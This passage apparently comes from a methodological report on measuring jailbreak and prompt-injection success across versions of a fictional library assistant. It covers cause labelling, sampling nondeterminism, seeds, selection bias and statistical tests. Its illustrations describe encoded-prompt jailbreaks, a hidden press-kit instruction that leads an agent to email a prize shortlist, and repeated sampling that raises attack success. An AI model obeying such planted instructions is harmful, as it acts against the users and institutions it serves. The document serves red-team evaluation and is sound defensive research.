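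Later taxonomies use these ideas differently. Peláez-González and colleagues turn both into categories of attack and add two more, one for attacks that exploit a lack of robustness to small changes in a prompt and one for attacks that mix the other types. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) uses mismatched generalisation to explain one of its seven families of technique, encoding and obfuscation. Archivists who adopt either scheme may file every encoded prompt under mismatched generalisation as soon as it arrives. The label then adds no information beyond the name of the technique, although it looks like a finding about the model. Peláez-González and colleagues write that the reasons for these failures "remain insufficiently understood".

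A tester can check the explanation in a particular case. If a model refuses a request in plain text, answers it when it is encoded, and correctly handles harmless requests in the same encoding, its safety training probably doesn't cover that encoding. But an input filter that reads only plain text would produce the same three results. Running the model without the filter would distinguish these explanations. If the model still refuses only the plain version, its safety training doesn't cover the encoding, but if it answers both versions, the refusals came from the filter. With a downloadable model, the developer could then add refusals in that encoding to the training data and see whether attacks in other encodings still work.

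### How often cause labels are wrong

Software security has a much longer history of labelling causes. The US National Vulnerability Database gives each known software flaw a code that identifies the underlying weakness. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a system of language models to compare these codes with the evidence for 15,556 flaws in open-source software. The system flagged 564 codes as contradicting the evidence. Two researchers reviewed them all and confirmed that 434 were wrong. Of those, 23.1% described an outcome of the flaw instead of its root cause.

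In one such case, encryption software could reuse a number meant to be used only once with each key, which let attackers recover secret material. The database labelled the flaw "exposure of sensitive information", which described the result, so anyone searching for flaws with the same cause would have missed it. Labelling Folio-2's failure "data leak" would hide its cause in the same way.

The 434 errors are only 2.8% of the records, although the true number is probably higher because the system missed 16% of known errors in a separate test. Imprecise labels were far more common. About 31% of the codes were defensible but differed from the one the system selected as the best fit. Precision also depended more on which organisation had assigned the labels than on the year, project or programming language. If a developer has different teams label the attacks on version 1 and version 2, an apparent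 change in causes could therefore come from differences in how the teams label.

The analogy with AI holds best for components made of ordinary software. An investigator can read the settings of the email tool or the code of a filter, much as Nong and colleagues read the patch for each flaw. No such patch shows which part of a model's training made it obey a hidden note. Errors in labels that blame the model are therefore harder to detect and may well be more common, but the audit can't provide a rate for them.

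Studies of failed AI agents offer more direct evidence, though mostly from ordinary tasks rather than attacks. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for which component was responsible and 0.64 for which step was decisive. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 83.3% of labels for patterns of failure, but only after they had discussed and aligned their definitions. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases from an established collection that several annotators had labelled and reconciled. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain, and in seven of those cases they found no clear error at the labelled step.

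Language models do worse at this task. *ReCast* (2026) used three models to identify the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All the valid answers agreed in 766 cases, two out of three agreed in 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best method without replay found the right step 30.3% of the time with the full record and 19% without the agents' inputs. Letting it rerun the agent raised the figure only to 33.3%. The evidence stored with a label should therefore show whether the label comes from a controlled replay, a person's reading or a model's guess.

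### Changing the taxonomy and admitting ignorance

New attacks sometimes don't fit the existing classes. Damianakis and Psounis add a class only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, can't be treated as a technique within an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources and calls for a different kind of defence. They merge two classes that turn out to share a mechanism. Strict rules like these keep classes from multiplying, but any change to the classes still affects comparisons over time.

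A tester can merge two categories by relabeling the old records automatically, but splitting one requires someone to read the records again. If an archive divides "filter failure" into "hidden text" and "unfamiliar language" and applies the new labels only to Folio-3, the old category will seem to disappear and two new ones to emerge. As with a change of judge, the tester should relabel the records for both versions blind and keep the old labels. Later labels aren't always better. Nong and colleagues describe a flaw that had the correct code when it was published and gained an unsupported second one three days later.

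Some failures will have no convincing explanation, so labellers need an "unknown" label. This should be separate from "not yet examined", which means nobody has looked, and from "other", which means the cause is clear but has no category. Suppose testers trace 55 of 100 successful attacks on Folio-2 to the model and 45 to the filter. For Folio-3, they trace 40 of 100 to the model and 30 to the filter, and can't explain the remaining 30. The model could then be responsible for anywhere from 40 to 70 of the attacks on Folio-3, so its share may have fallen or risen. If the labellers had been forced to choose, and had blamed the filter whenever they were unsure, the archive would have shown an unsupported 15-point improvement in the model.

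## Why the same prompt gets different answers

A tester can ask Folio-2 the same question twice and get a refusal the first time and the murderer's name the second, even though the model hasn't changed. One possible reason is that the software, by design, draws each token at random at any temperature above zero, so it sometimes produces an unlikely answer instead of a likely refusal. The other is that computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ between runs, which slightly changes the model's score for each token. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but rounding differences can still change the answer.

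### How a rounding difference changes a verdict

Suppose "I" and "The" are almost tied as Folio-2's first token. "I" would lead to "I can't give away the ending", and "The" would lead to "The doctor did it". In one run, "I" scores 14.02 and "The" scores 14.00. At temperature zero the software picks the token with the higher score, so Folio-2 refuses. In the next run, different rounding changes the scores to 14.00 and 14.01, so the software picks "The" and Folio-2 names the murderer. The archive records a failed attack and then a successful one because the gap between the two scores changed by 0.03.

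At temperature 1, the same shift would have little effect. If these were the only two possible tokens, the probability of "I" would fall from 50.5% to 49.8%, changing fewer than one response in 100. Temperature zero makes responses to most prompts more repeatable, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change the whole response.

Changes happen where the top two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, which is rare. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of agents running on small downloadable models, compared two ways of computing the same responses at temperature zero. In one compressed model, the chosen token changed at 19 of the 42 positions where the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and at none of the 8,038 positions where they were more than 3 apart.

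*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured token probabilities instead of chosen tokens, using four models on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Rounding moved a token's probability noticeably when it was between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it was close to 0 or 1. The paper suggests that a tester may be able to use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how much rounding affects a response. An archive could therefore store the probabilities of the first few tokens, where the provider reveals them, and flag verdicts that depended on a close choice between tokens. This would miss responses that begin by refusing and turn harmful later.

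### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

The rounding varies with the order of addition because computers store only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model repeatedly adds up thousands of numbers to score each token.

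The calculations that produce a response rarely depend on which of a graphics chip's processors finishes first, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time. For these reasons, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued in September 2025 that a common explanation for different answers is mostly wrong. That explanation is that the chip splits each sum among many processors and adds the parts in whatever order they finish.

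The company instead blames the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together because this is faster, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the group, which changes the order of addition. Folio-2's prompt might share the chip with three other requests at night and 30 in the afternoon. The text of those requests doesn't affect the calculation, but the number of them does, and a tester can't control how busy the server is.

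Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, a property it calls *batch invariance*, all 1,000 responses were identical.

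The experiment used one harmless prompt, and both birthplaces are correct, so it shows that the wording varies but not how often a safety verdict would change. It also shows how rare changes accumulate in a long response. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 500-token response would have about a 39% chance of changing somewhere. After the first change, the texts soon have little in common. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model, first one at a time and then on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but for most requests almost none matched immediately after it.

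#### Stored prefixes and reduced precision

Responses can vary even on a server with only one user. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so servers save time by storing and reusing their intermediate results for the opening part, or *prefix*. The stored results can differ slightly from freshly computed ones, probably because the server calculated parts of them one token at a time, while a fresh computation would process those parts in large blocks.

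*Same Request, Different Answer* isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, for 80 agent tasks that required tools. The team first ran the tasks twice without reuse in each of ten combinations of model, software and precision, and every token matched. Switching reuse on changed many of the runs. For Qwen2.5-7B with the usual 16-bit weights, 37.4% of tasks differed from the runs without reuse.

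Many people run models at lower precision, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At four bits, the share of tasks that differed rose to 82.5%. Near-ties were hardly more common, but reusing a prefix changed the scores more. Converting the four-bit weights back into a 16-bit file reduced the share to 33.4%, so most of the increase came from how the software calculates with compressed weights. Other software may behave differently.

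Compression also changes the model itself. Even without prefix reuse, the compressed model took a different course from the original 16-bit model in 77 of 80 tasks. A tester who runs version 1 at 16 bits and version 2 at four bits changes both the version and the precision, so an attack record should state the precision.

Requests the server processed earlier can also change the answer. llama.cpp, the program used in most of these tests, keeps a second store of past conversations by default. When the team ran the same 80 tasks twice on one server, 31 results changed with this store switched on and one changed with it switched off. The command for clearing stored results reported success but left them in place. Testers using such software can restart the server before each run and keep the prompts in the same order.

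Two responses can differ in wording and still get the same verdict. On 500 school mathematics problems, the four-bit model's responses with and without prefix reuse differed for 45.4% of problems, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. The model answered 459 problems correctly with reuse and 453 without. Safety verdicts may behave similarly, with individual results changing in both directions while the overall rate moves little, but a mathematics test can't establish that.

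### Deterministic serving and its cost

With *deterministic serving*, a server always gives the same output for the same input and settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The mode builds on the batch-invariant calculations from Thinking Machines Lab. These calculations are slower because they can't divide up the work in the fastest way for each group of requests. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a small Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses normally and 42 seconds with the best version of the company's method.

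Gond and colleagues found that SGLang running Llama-3.1-8B processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in deterministic mode, depending on the length of the prompts and responses. A replay that normally takes ten hours would therefore take about 13 to 16 hours, which most testers could accept for an archive.

The slowdown is harder to accept for a provider with many customers. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, all of them had to use the slower calculations, and the speed fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

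LLM-42, the team's alternative, first generates tokens by the fast method. It then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition, and discards everything after the first token that doesn't match. Only requests that need deterministic output go through this check. In the same test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed deterministic output, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the eighth. These results come from LLM-42's developers and cover one small model.

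Deterministic serving is most useful for audits, because a reviewer can regenerate a stored response and check that it matches. The responses may not match on a different chip or a later software version. Outside testers of a hosted model can use deterministic serving only if the provider offers it.

Deterministic serving is less useful for comparing versions. Suppose Folio-2 and Folio-3 are both almost evenly split between refusing and naming the murderer. Deterministic serving might make Folio-2 refuse every time and Folio-3 comply every time. The tester would then see a repeatable regression, even though the two models are almost equally likely to fail.

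### What a fixed seed does

Above temperature zero, the software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting value called the *seed*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, states that reusing a seed makes a response repeatable only if the model, its input, the method of drawing tokens and the numerical conditions also stay the same. Rounding differences can therefore change the response even with the same seed.

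If all other conditions are fixed, sending a prompt many times with the same seed gives no more information about how often an attack works than sending it once. Suppose Folio-2 gives away the ending in 30% of responses, and seed 42 happens to produce a refusal. A tester who sends the prompt 100 times with seed 42 will get 100 refusals and may conclude that the attack never works. With 100 different seeds, the attack would succeed about 30 times.

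Giving two model versions the same seed doesn't ensure that they use the same random number for the same choice. Suppose the generator's first four numbers are 0.62, 0.15, 0.91 and 0.33, and the software picks the refusal when the number is below the probability of refusing. Folio-2 has a 60% chance of refusing to name the murderer and makes that choice at its first token. The number is 0.62, so it names the murderer. Folio-3 also has a 60% chance of refusing but has learned to begin with "Good question!", which takes up three tokens. It makes the choice at its fourth token, where the number is 0.33, so it refuses. The tester would see an apparent improvement, although both versions are equally likely to give away the ending.

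If two model versions run with the same seed, their token choices may be loosely related at first, while their texts and probabilities are still similar. Once the texts differ, each version applies the same random number to a different set of token probabilities. A tester can still compare the versions prompt by prompt, using several seeds for each, but shouldn't treat two responses with the same seed as a matched pair.

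### How often verdicts change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often changing the random seed or temperature changes a safety verdict. He sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four downloadable models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the verdict changed at least once.

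| Model | All 20 configurations | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The seed doesn't matter at temperature zero, so the middle column shows the effect of repeating the test five times. The changes there come from rounding and from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and could give different verdicts on the same text.

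Larsen checked the judge by looking at requests for which all five responses at temperature zero were identical. The judge gave conflicting verdicts on one of the 643 such requests for Llama and nine of the 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed verdicts. It could have caused many more, because at the same rate of inconsistency across all 876 requests, it alone would have changed about 51 verdicts. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two of about 45 changed verdicts. The difference in stability between these models at temperature zero may be partly due to the judge scoring Llama's responses more consistently.

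Using three verdicts instead of two also raises the measured rate of change, since a response can move from refusal to partial compliance without becoming clearly harmful. Averaged over the four models, the verdict changed for 24.9% of requests with three verdicts. With two, it changed for 17.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful and 11.4% if it counts as safe. Verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm, so the mix of requests in an archive affects how much its verdicts vary.

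These were plain requests, not crafted attacks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines when jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another. The team applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each from 20 downloadable models at a temperature of 0.6. A judge scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

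For most prompts, all ten responses received the same score. But for about a quarter of prompts, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75 apart, and for nearly one in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1. A tester who stored only one response to a prompt in this last group could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success. Some of this spread may again be judge noise, because the judge used the StrongREJECT instructions, which produced many false positives in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

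When responses vary this much, the result depends on how a tester combines their scores. Angell and colleagues use the average score to measure a jailbreak's strength and the highest score to measure its success. A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The highest score can rise but not fall as a tester draws more responses, and *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in measured success occurs as testers go from a small to a moderate number of responses.

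Archives of successful attacks are especially misleading here because some of the attacks succeeded only by chance. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), inputs that had worked once on six hosted models succeeded in only 15% to 52% of repeats at temperature zero, depending on the model. A developer who replayed such an archive once on an unchanged model could mistake the lower success rate for a large improvement. The provider may also have changed the model between the two tests, and an outside tester may not be able to distinguish that from random variation.

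### Why small differences grow in agents

An agent repeatedly writes a response, turns it into an action, observes the result and adds it to the text it will read next. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token can change the action and therefore everything the agent sees afterwards.

Suppose a librarian asks Folio-2 to prepare a note on a new novel, and the publisher's press kit contains a hidden instruction to email the prize shortlist. In one run, Folio-2 opens the press kit first, reads the instruction and emails the shortlist. In another, a near-tie goes the other way and Folio-2 searches the catalogue first, finds a summary there and writes the note without ever opening the press kit. A judge would record the first run as a successful attack and the second as a failed one, although Folio-2 did not resist any instruction in the second run.

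Differences between runs tend to appear early, so they can affect many later steps. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, tasks took about ten requests to the model on average. In runs that differed, the first difference typically came within the first few requests and within the first 20 or so tokens of the response. The agents completed too few tasks to show whether reusing prefixes affected their success rate. Longer tasks are also more likely to differ between runs. If each step had a 5% chance of going differently, about 40% of ten-step runs would differ.

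Fixing the seed doesn't prevent changes in the agent's environment. A web page may change between runs, a database may return a new entry, or a tool may time out. A tester can remove some of this variation by restoring the same copy of the environment before each run. Replaying recorded tool results also helps, but only as long as the agent makes the same calls.

The tester should also record how often the agent reaches the planted instruction. Suppose Folio-2 opens the press kit in 80 of 100 runs and sends the shortlist in 48, while Folio-3 opens it in 40 and sends the shortlist in 24. The attack success rate has halved, but both versions obey the instruction in 60% of the runs in which they read it. Folio-3 is safer in this task because it opens the press kit less often, and it may lose that advantage if a librarian asks it to summarise the press kit.

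## Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the library replays its archived attacks on Folio-3 and fewer of them work than on Folio-2. The same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, so the two counts would probably differ even if the versions were identical. The library needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

An attack input's *success probability*, written *p*, is the chance that it succeeds on one draw from one target model. One stored verdict is weak evidence of *p*. Sending the input many times gives a better estimate but can't correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

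### One try or many

For *N* inputs with success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the one-try rate and the rate of at least one success in *k* independent tries are

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Two versions can have the same one-try rate and very different rates after several tries. Suppose every input has a 5% chance of success on each try against version A, while against version B 5% of inputs always succeed and the rest never do. Both versions have a one-try rate of 5%. If an attacker tries each input 20 times, the share that succeed at least once rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, against A but stays at 5% against B. B is easier to repair, because the developer can list the inputs that work.

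In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, depended on the number of tries. One attack makes random changes to the text of a request, and the other, ADV-LLM, uses a language model to write the attack. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one try, but the random changes succeeded more often with 15. A developer who compared two model versions with one try each could get their order wrong for the same reason.

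Feng and colleagues assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of tries, *k*, is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks in proportion to *k*^−α, where α depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of tries halves that share. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Such a forecast could save a tester many queries, but it would fail for version B, where most inputs have no chance of success.

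Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison between one method's success rate with a single response and another's with the best of 392 responses. The first method had produced 500 versions of its added text for each request, so they suggest a fairer count, in which that method succeeds if any of 392 of those versions works.

They also tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent the 160 prompts from Chu's comparison of 17 jailbreak methods to a small Llama 2 model, unaltered, 50 times each at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu's team had reported 31% for the same plain prompts with one response each, and 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and a temperature of 2 is unusually high, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of the best jailbreak's apparent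 advantage over a plain request could come from the extra tries.

It isn't always clear whether a published rate counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts, or 1.2%. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, although responses are what users receive. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. A later version that also had four flagged prompts could therefore have a rate per response several times higher or lower.

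### The bias from keeping only successes

Many archives contain only attacks that worked, and some of those worked by luck. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 inputs to a model once each. Of these, 900 each have a 2% chance of succeeding, and the other 100 each have a 60% chance. The tester then replays all 1,000 on the unchanged model. The table gives the expected results.

| Success probability | Inputs | Successes in first pass | First-pass successes that work again | First-pass failures that now work |
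|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 0.4 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 36 | 42 |

A tester who kept only the 78 successes would see 36 of them work again and report that the developer had repaired the other 42 weaknesses. But 42 of the 922 attacks that failed the first time would now succeed, so the total would still be 78. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone selects cases for an extreme result and then measures them again.

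Chance can inflate success rates through the judge's verdicts as well as the model's responses. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. They attribute the drop to randomness in the judge.

A stricter admission rule reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the tester archives only inputs that succeed twice in a row, about 36 will qualify, nearly all from the 60% group. About 22 will work in the next replay, so 41% of them will still appear to have been fixed. This happens because the rule selects only inputs with a 100% success record, while no input in this example has a true success probability above 60%.

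The developer can get a fair baseline by replaying the 78 successful attacks on the old and new versions at the same time. If nothing has changed, about 36 should succeed on each version. If the old version is no longer available, the developer needs records of further draws from it that were not used to select the attacks in order to tell how much of the fall is due to chance.

### Comparing the same inputs

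A replay sends both versions the same inputs, so a tester can compare the verdicts pair by pair. Suppose the library sends 400 inputs once to each version of its assistant and keeps both failures and successes.

| | Folio-3 gives away the ending | Folio-3 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Folio-2 gives away the ending** | 40 | 30 |
| **Folio-2 doesn't** | 12 | 318 |

The attacks succeed 70 times on Folio-2 (17.5%) and 52 times on Folio-3 (13%). If these results came from two unrelated samples of 400 and the versions were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the library couldn't claim an improvement.

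The paired test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 42 inputs on which the two versions received different verdicts. If the versions are equally vulnerable, each of these inputs is as likely to favour one version as the other. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, would then occur about 0.8% of the time. The test is more sensitive because it ignores inputs that are easy or hard for both versions, which add noise to each rate but provide no information about the difference.

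Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this test for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has damaged it. They calculate that treating the two sets of results as unrelated typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. When they reran an unchanged Llama model on about 25,000 test questions, 1.3% of the scores changed, so changed verdicts alone are poor evidence that a model has changed.

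The imbalance between gains and losses distinguishes a real change from chance. Two compressed forms of this model each changed about 9% of the scores. Gains and losses nearly cancelled in one, but in the other, losses outnumbered gains enough to lower accuracy by 0.79 points. Chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in 10,000 tests. These tests measured ability, but the calculation is the same for attacks.

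The paired test is misleading when the archive contains only successful attacks. In the earlier example, 42 of the 78 stored successes fail when the tester replays them on the unchanged model. All 42 changes go from success to failure, so the test would give overwhelming evidence of a repair even though the model is the same.

#### Repeated draws per input

With several draws per input, the tester can compare each input's share of successes on the two versions and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of this average as

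$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{K_1} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{K_2}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of draws per input from the two versions. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure the random variation between draws, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from input to input. Extra draws per input reduce only the error from random variation between draws.

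For the 1,000 inputs in the selection example, two passes over an unchanged model with one draw per input would typically differ by about 0.9 points. With five draws per input, this falls to 0.4 points. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, and the true difference between versions varies from question to question. Going from one draw per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More draws could not reduce it below about 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 198 questions.

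Which uncertainty matters depends on the claim. If the library wants to know only whether these 400 inputs work less often on Folio-3, the random draws are the only source of chance, and enough repeated runs will answer the question. If it wants to generalise to similar inputs that it hasn't collected, it also needs more inputs.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between draws. In one of Miller's examples, doing so triples the smallest variance the tester can reach, because it rounds each input's success probability to 0 or 1, and repeating the draws can't undo the rounding.

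### Attempts that share a template

The calculations so far treat the inputs as independent, but attackers often produce many inputs from one template. If a template works, most of its variants may work too, so 40 variants provide much less information than 40 separate ideas. A common correction divides the number of inputs by the *design effect*,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of inputs per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of inputs from the same template. With ten inputs per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 inputs carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. With 25 per template it is 3.4, which leaves 294. Miller found an even larger effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

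Resampling whole templates is a more direct way to allow for the dependence. Suppose the library's 400 inputs came from ten templates with 40 inputs each. A computer draws ten templates at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in success rates on all their inputs. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error, as in the simulation for judge error.

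Resampling the templates can change the conclusion. Suppose the net improvement of 18 inputs on Folio-3 came entirely from template 7, and the gains and losses within each of the other nine cancelled out. About 35% of the random draws leave out template 7 and therefore show no improvement. The margin of error then runs from zero to 13.5 points, even though the paired test gave a probability of less than 1% that chance alone would produce such a large difference. The library has good evidence that Folio-3 resists template 7 better, but almost none that it would resist an eleventh template better.

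*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this kind of resampling to test whether further training changes a model's tendency to seek power, accept correction or refuse harmful requests. The power-seeking and correction tests have 30 questions each, with six wordings per question. Kaplan resamples the questions and keeps each question's six wordings together, so each test counts as 30 independent items instead of 180.

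If several templates exploit the same weakness, the tester should resample by root cause. Because cause labels are often uncertain, the tester should also check whether the conclusion holds when resampling by template. Resampling also needs a reasonable number of groups. If an archive has only six causes and one accounts for 90 of its 100 successes, the groups are too few and too uneven to give a useful margin of error, and the tester would do better to report each cause separately.

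The same method can check a ranking of several versions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly resampled the prompts and reranked the models. The last-placed model kept its place in 99% of the rounds, but the top two kept theirs in only 68% and the middle four in 27% to 48%, so the ranking was reliable about the worst model but not the best. It used at most 22 prompts per model, and a safety ranking from a similarly small archive could be just as unstable.

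Kaur points out that in an adaptive attack, an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, someone has to restart the attack without using what the expert learned.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Before testing, the tester should decide how small a change matters and how often the test should detect it. The second quantity is the test's *power*. Suppose the true success rate falls from 10% to 7%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, using separate samples for the two versions. The number of independent attempts per version is

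$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.07\times0.93)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many attempts.

Pairing can considerably reduce the number of inputs needed. If 5% of inputs work only on the old version and 2% only on the new one, the success rate still falls by three points, but about 600 inputs are enough. Pairing does not reduce the number if the two versions' results on an input are unrelated. Shared templates increase the number needed, and a design effect of 1.9 would raise the unpaired requirement from 1,350 to about 2,570 per version.

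Many safety tests are far smaller than this. Kaplan included 35 harmful requests from HarmBench and estimated that they could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, depending on the models. Kaur calculated how often eight published test sets would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect it 22.6% of the time, and the largest set, with 2,100, would detect it 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,670 prompts per version.

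Kaur assumed these harm rates and treated the prompts as independent, so the results reflect the size of the tests more than their quality. Half the sets had enough power when the starting rate was 8%. A test can therefore work well for attacks that often succeed but miss a doubling of the success rate for attacks that rarely do.

### When attacks almost never work

Even if a replay produces no successes, the true success rate could be above zero, and the tester can calculate an upper bound for it. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After no successes in 520 attempts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

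The next table, from Kaur's calculations, gives the chance that a test finds nothing although the model does have a weakness.

| True success rate | No successes in 520 attempts | No successes in 2,100 | No successes in 10,000 | Attempts needed to bring the chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

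A small test can rule out a 1% success rate but provides very little evidence about a rate of one in 10,000. That rate may still matter if the model serves millions of people or the harm is catastrophic.

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks a new version is equally likely to have kept the old attack success rate of 1% or halved it to 0.5%. After 520 attempts with no successes, the chance that the rate is still 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only to 44%.

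What a single success implies also depends on which pair of rates the tester compares. With the rarer pair, one success in 520 attempts raises the chance of the higher rate to about 61%. With the more common pair, it lowers that chance to about 13%, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five successes. Kaur concludes that no successes can be stronger evidence than one success. This is true for the more common pair, but there both results favour the safer hypothesis. A success that the tester can reproduce proves that the model can produce the harmful output, while no number of failed attacks can prove that it can't.

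Enlarging a fixed set of prompts stops being practical for very rare harms. Kaur calculates that if the old rate is below about one in 72,000, then even with no harmful responses to 100,000 prompts, the odds that the rate is unchanged rather than halved fall by less than half.

A more discriminating attack may help. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled search breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the 0.1% rate. If the search also broke 85% of the safe models, its failure would be much weaker evidence of safety. The tester therefore has to measure how often the search works on models with a known weakness, and at least estimate how often it works on models without one. The tester can measure the first rate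 on an old version that has the weakness and is still available.

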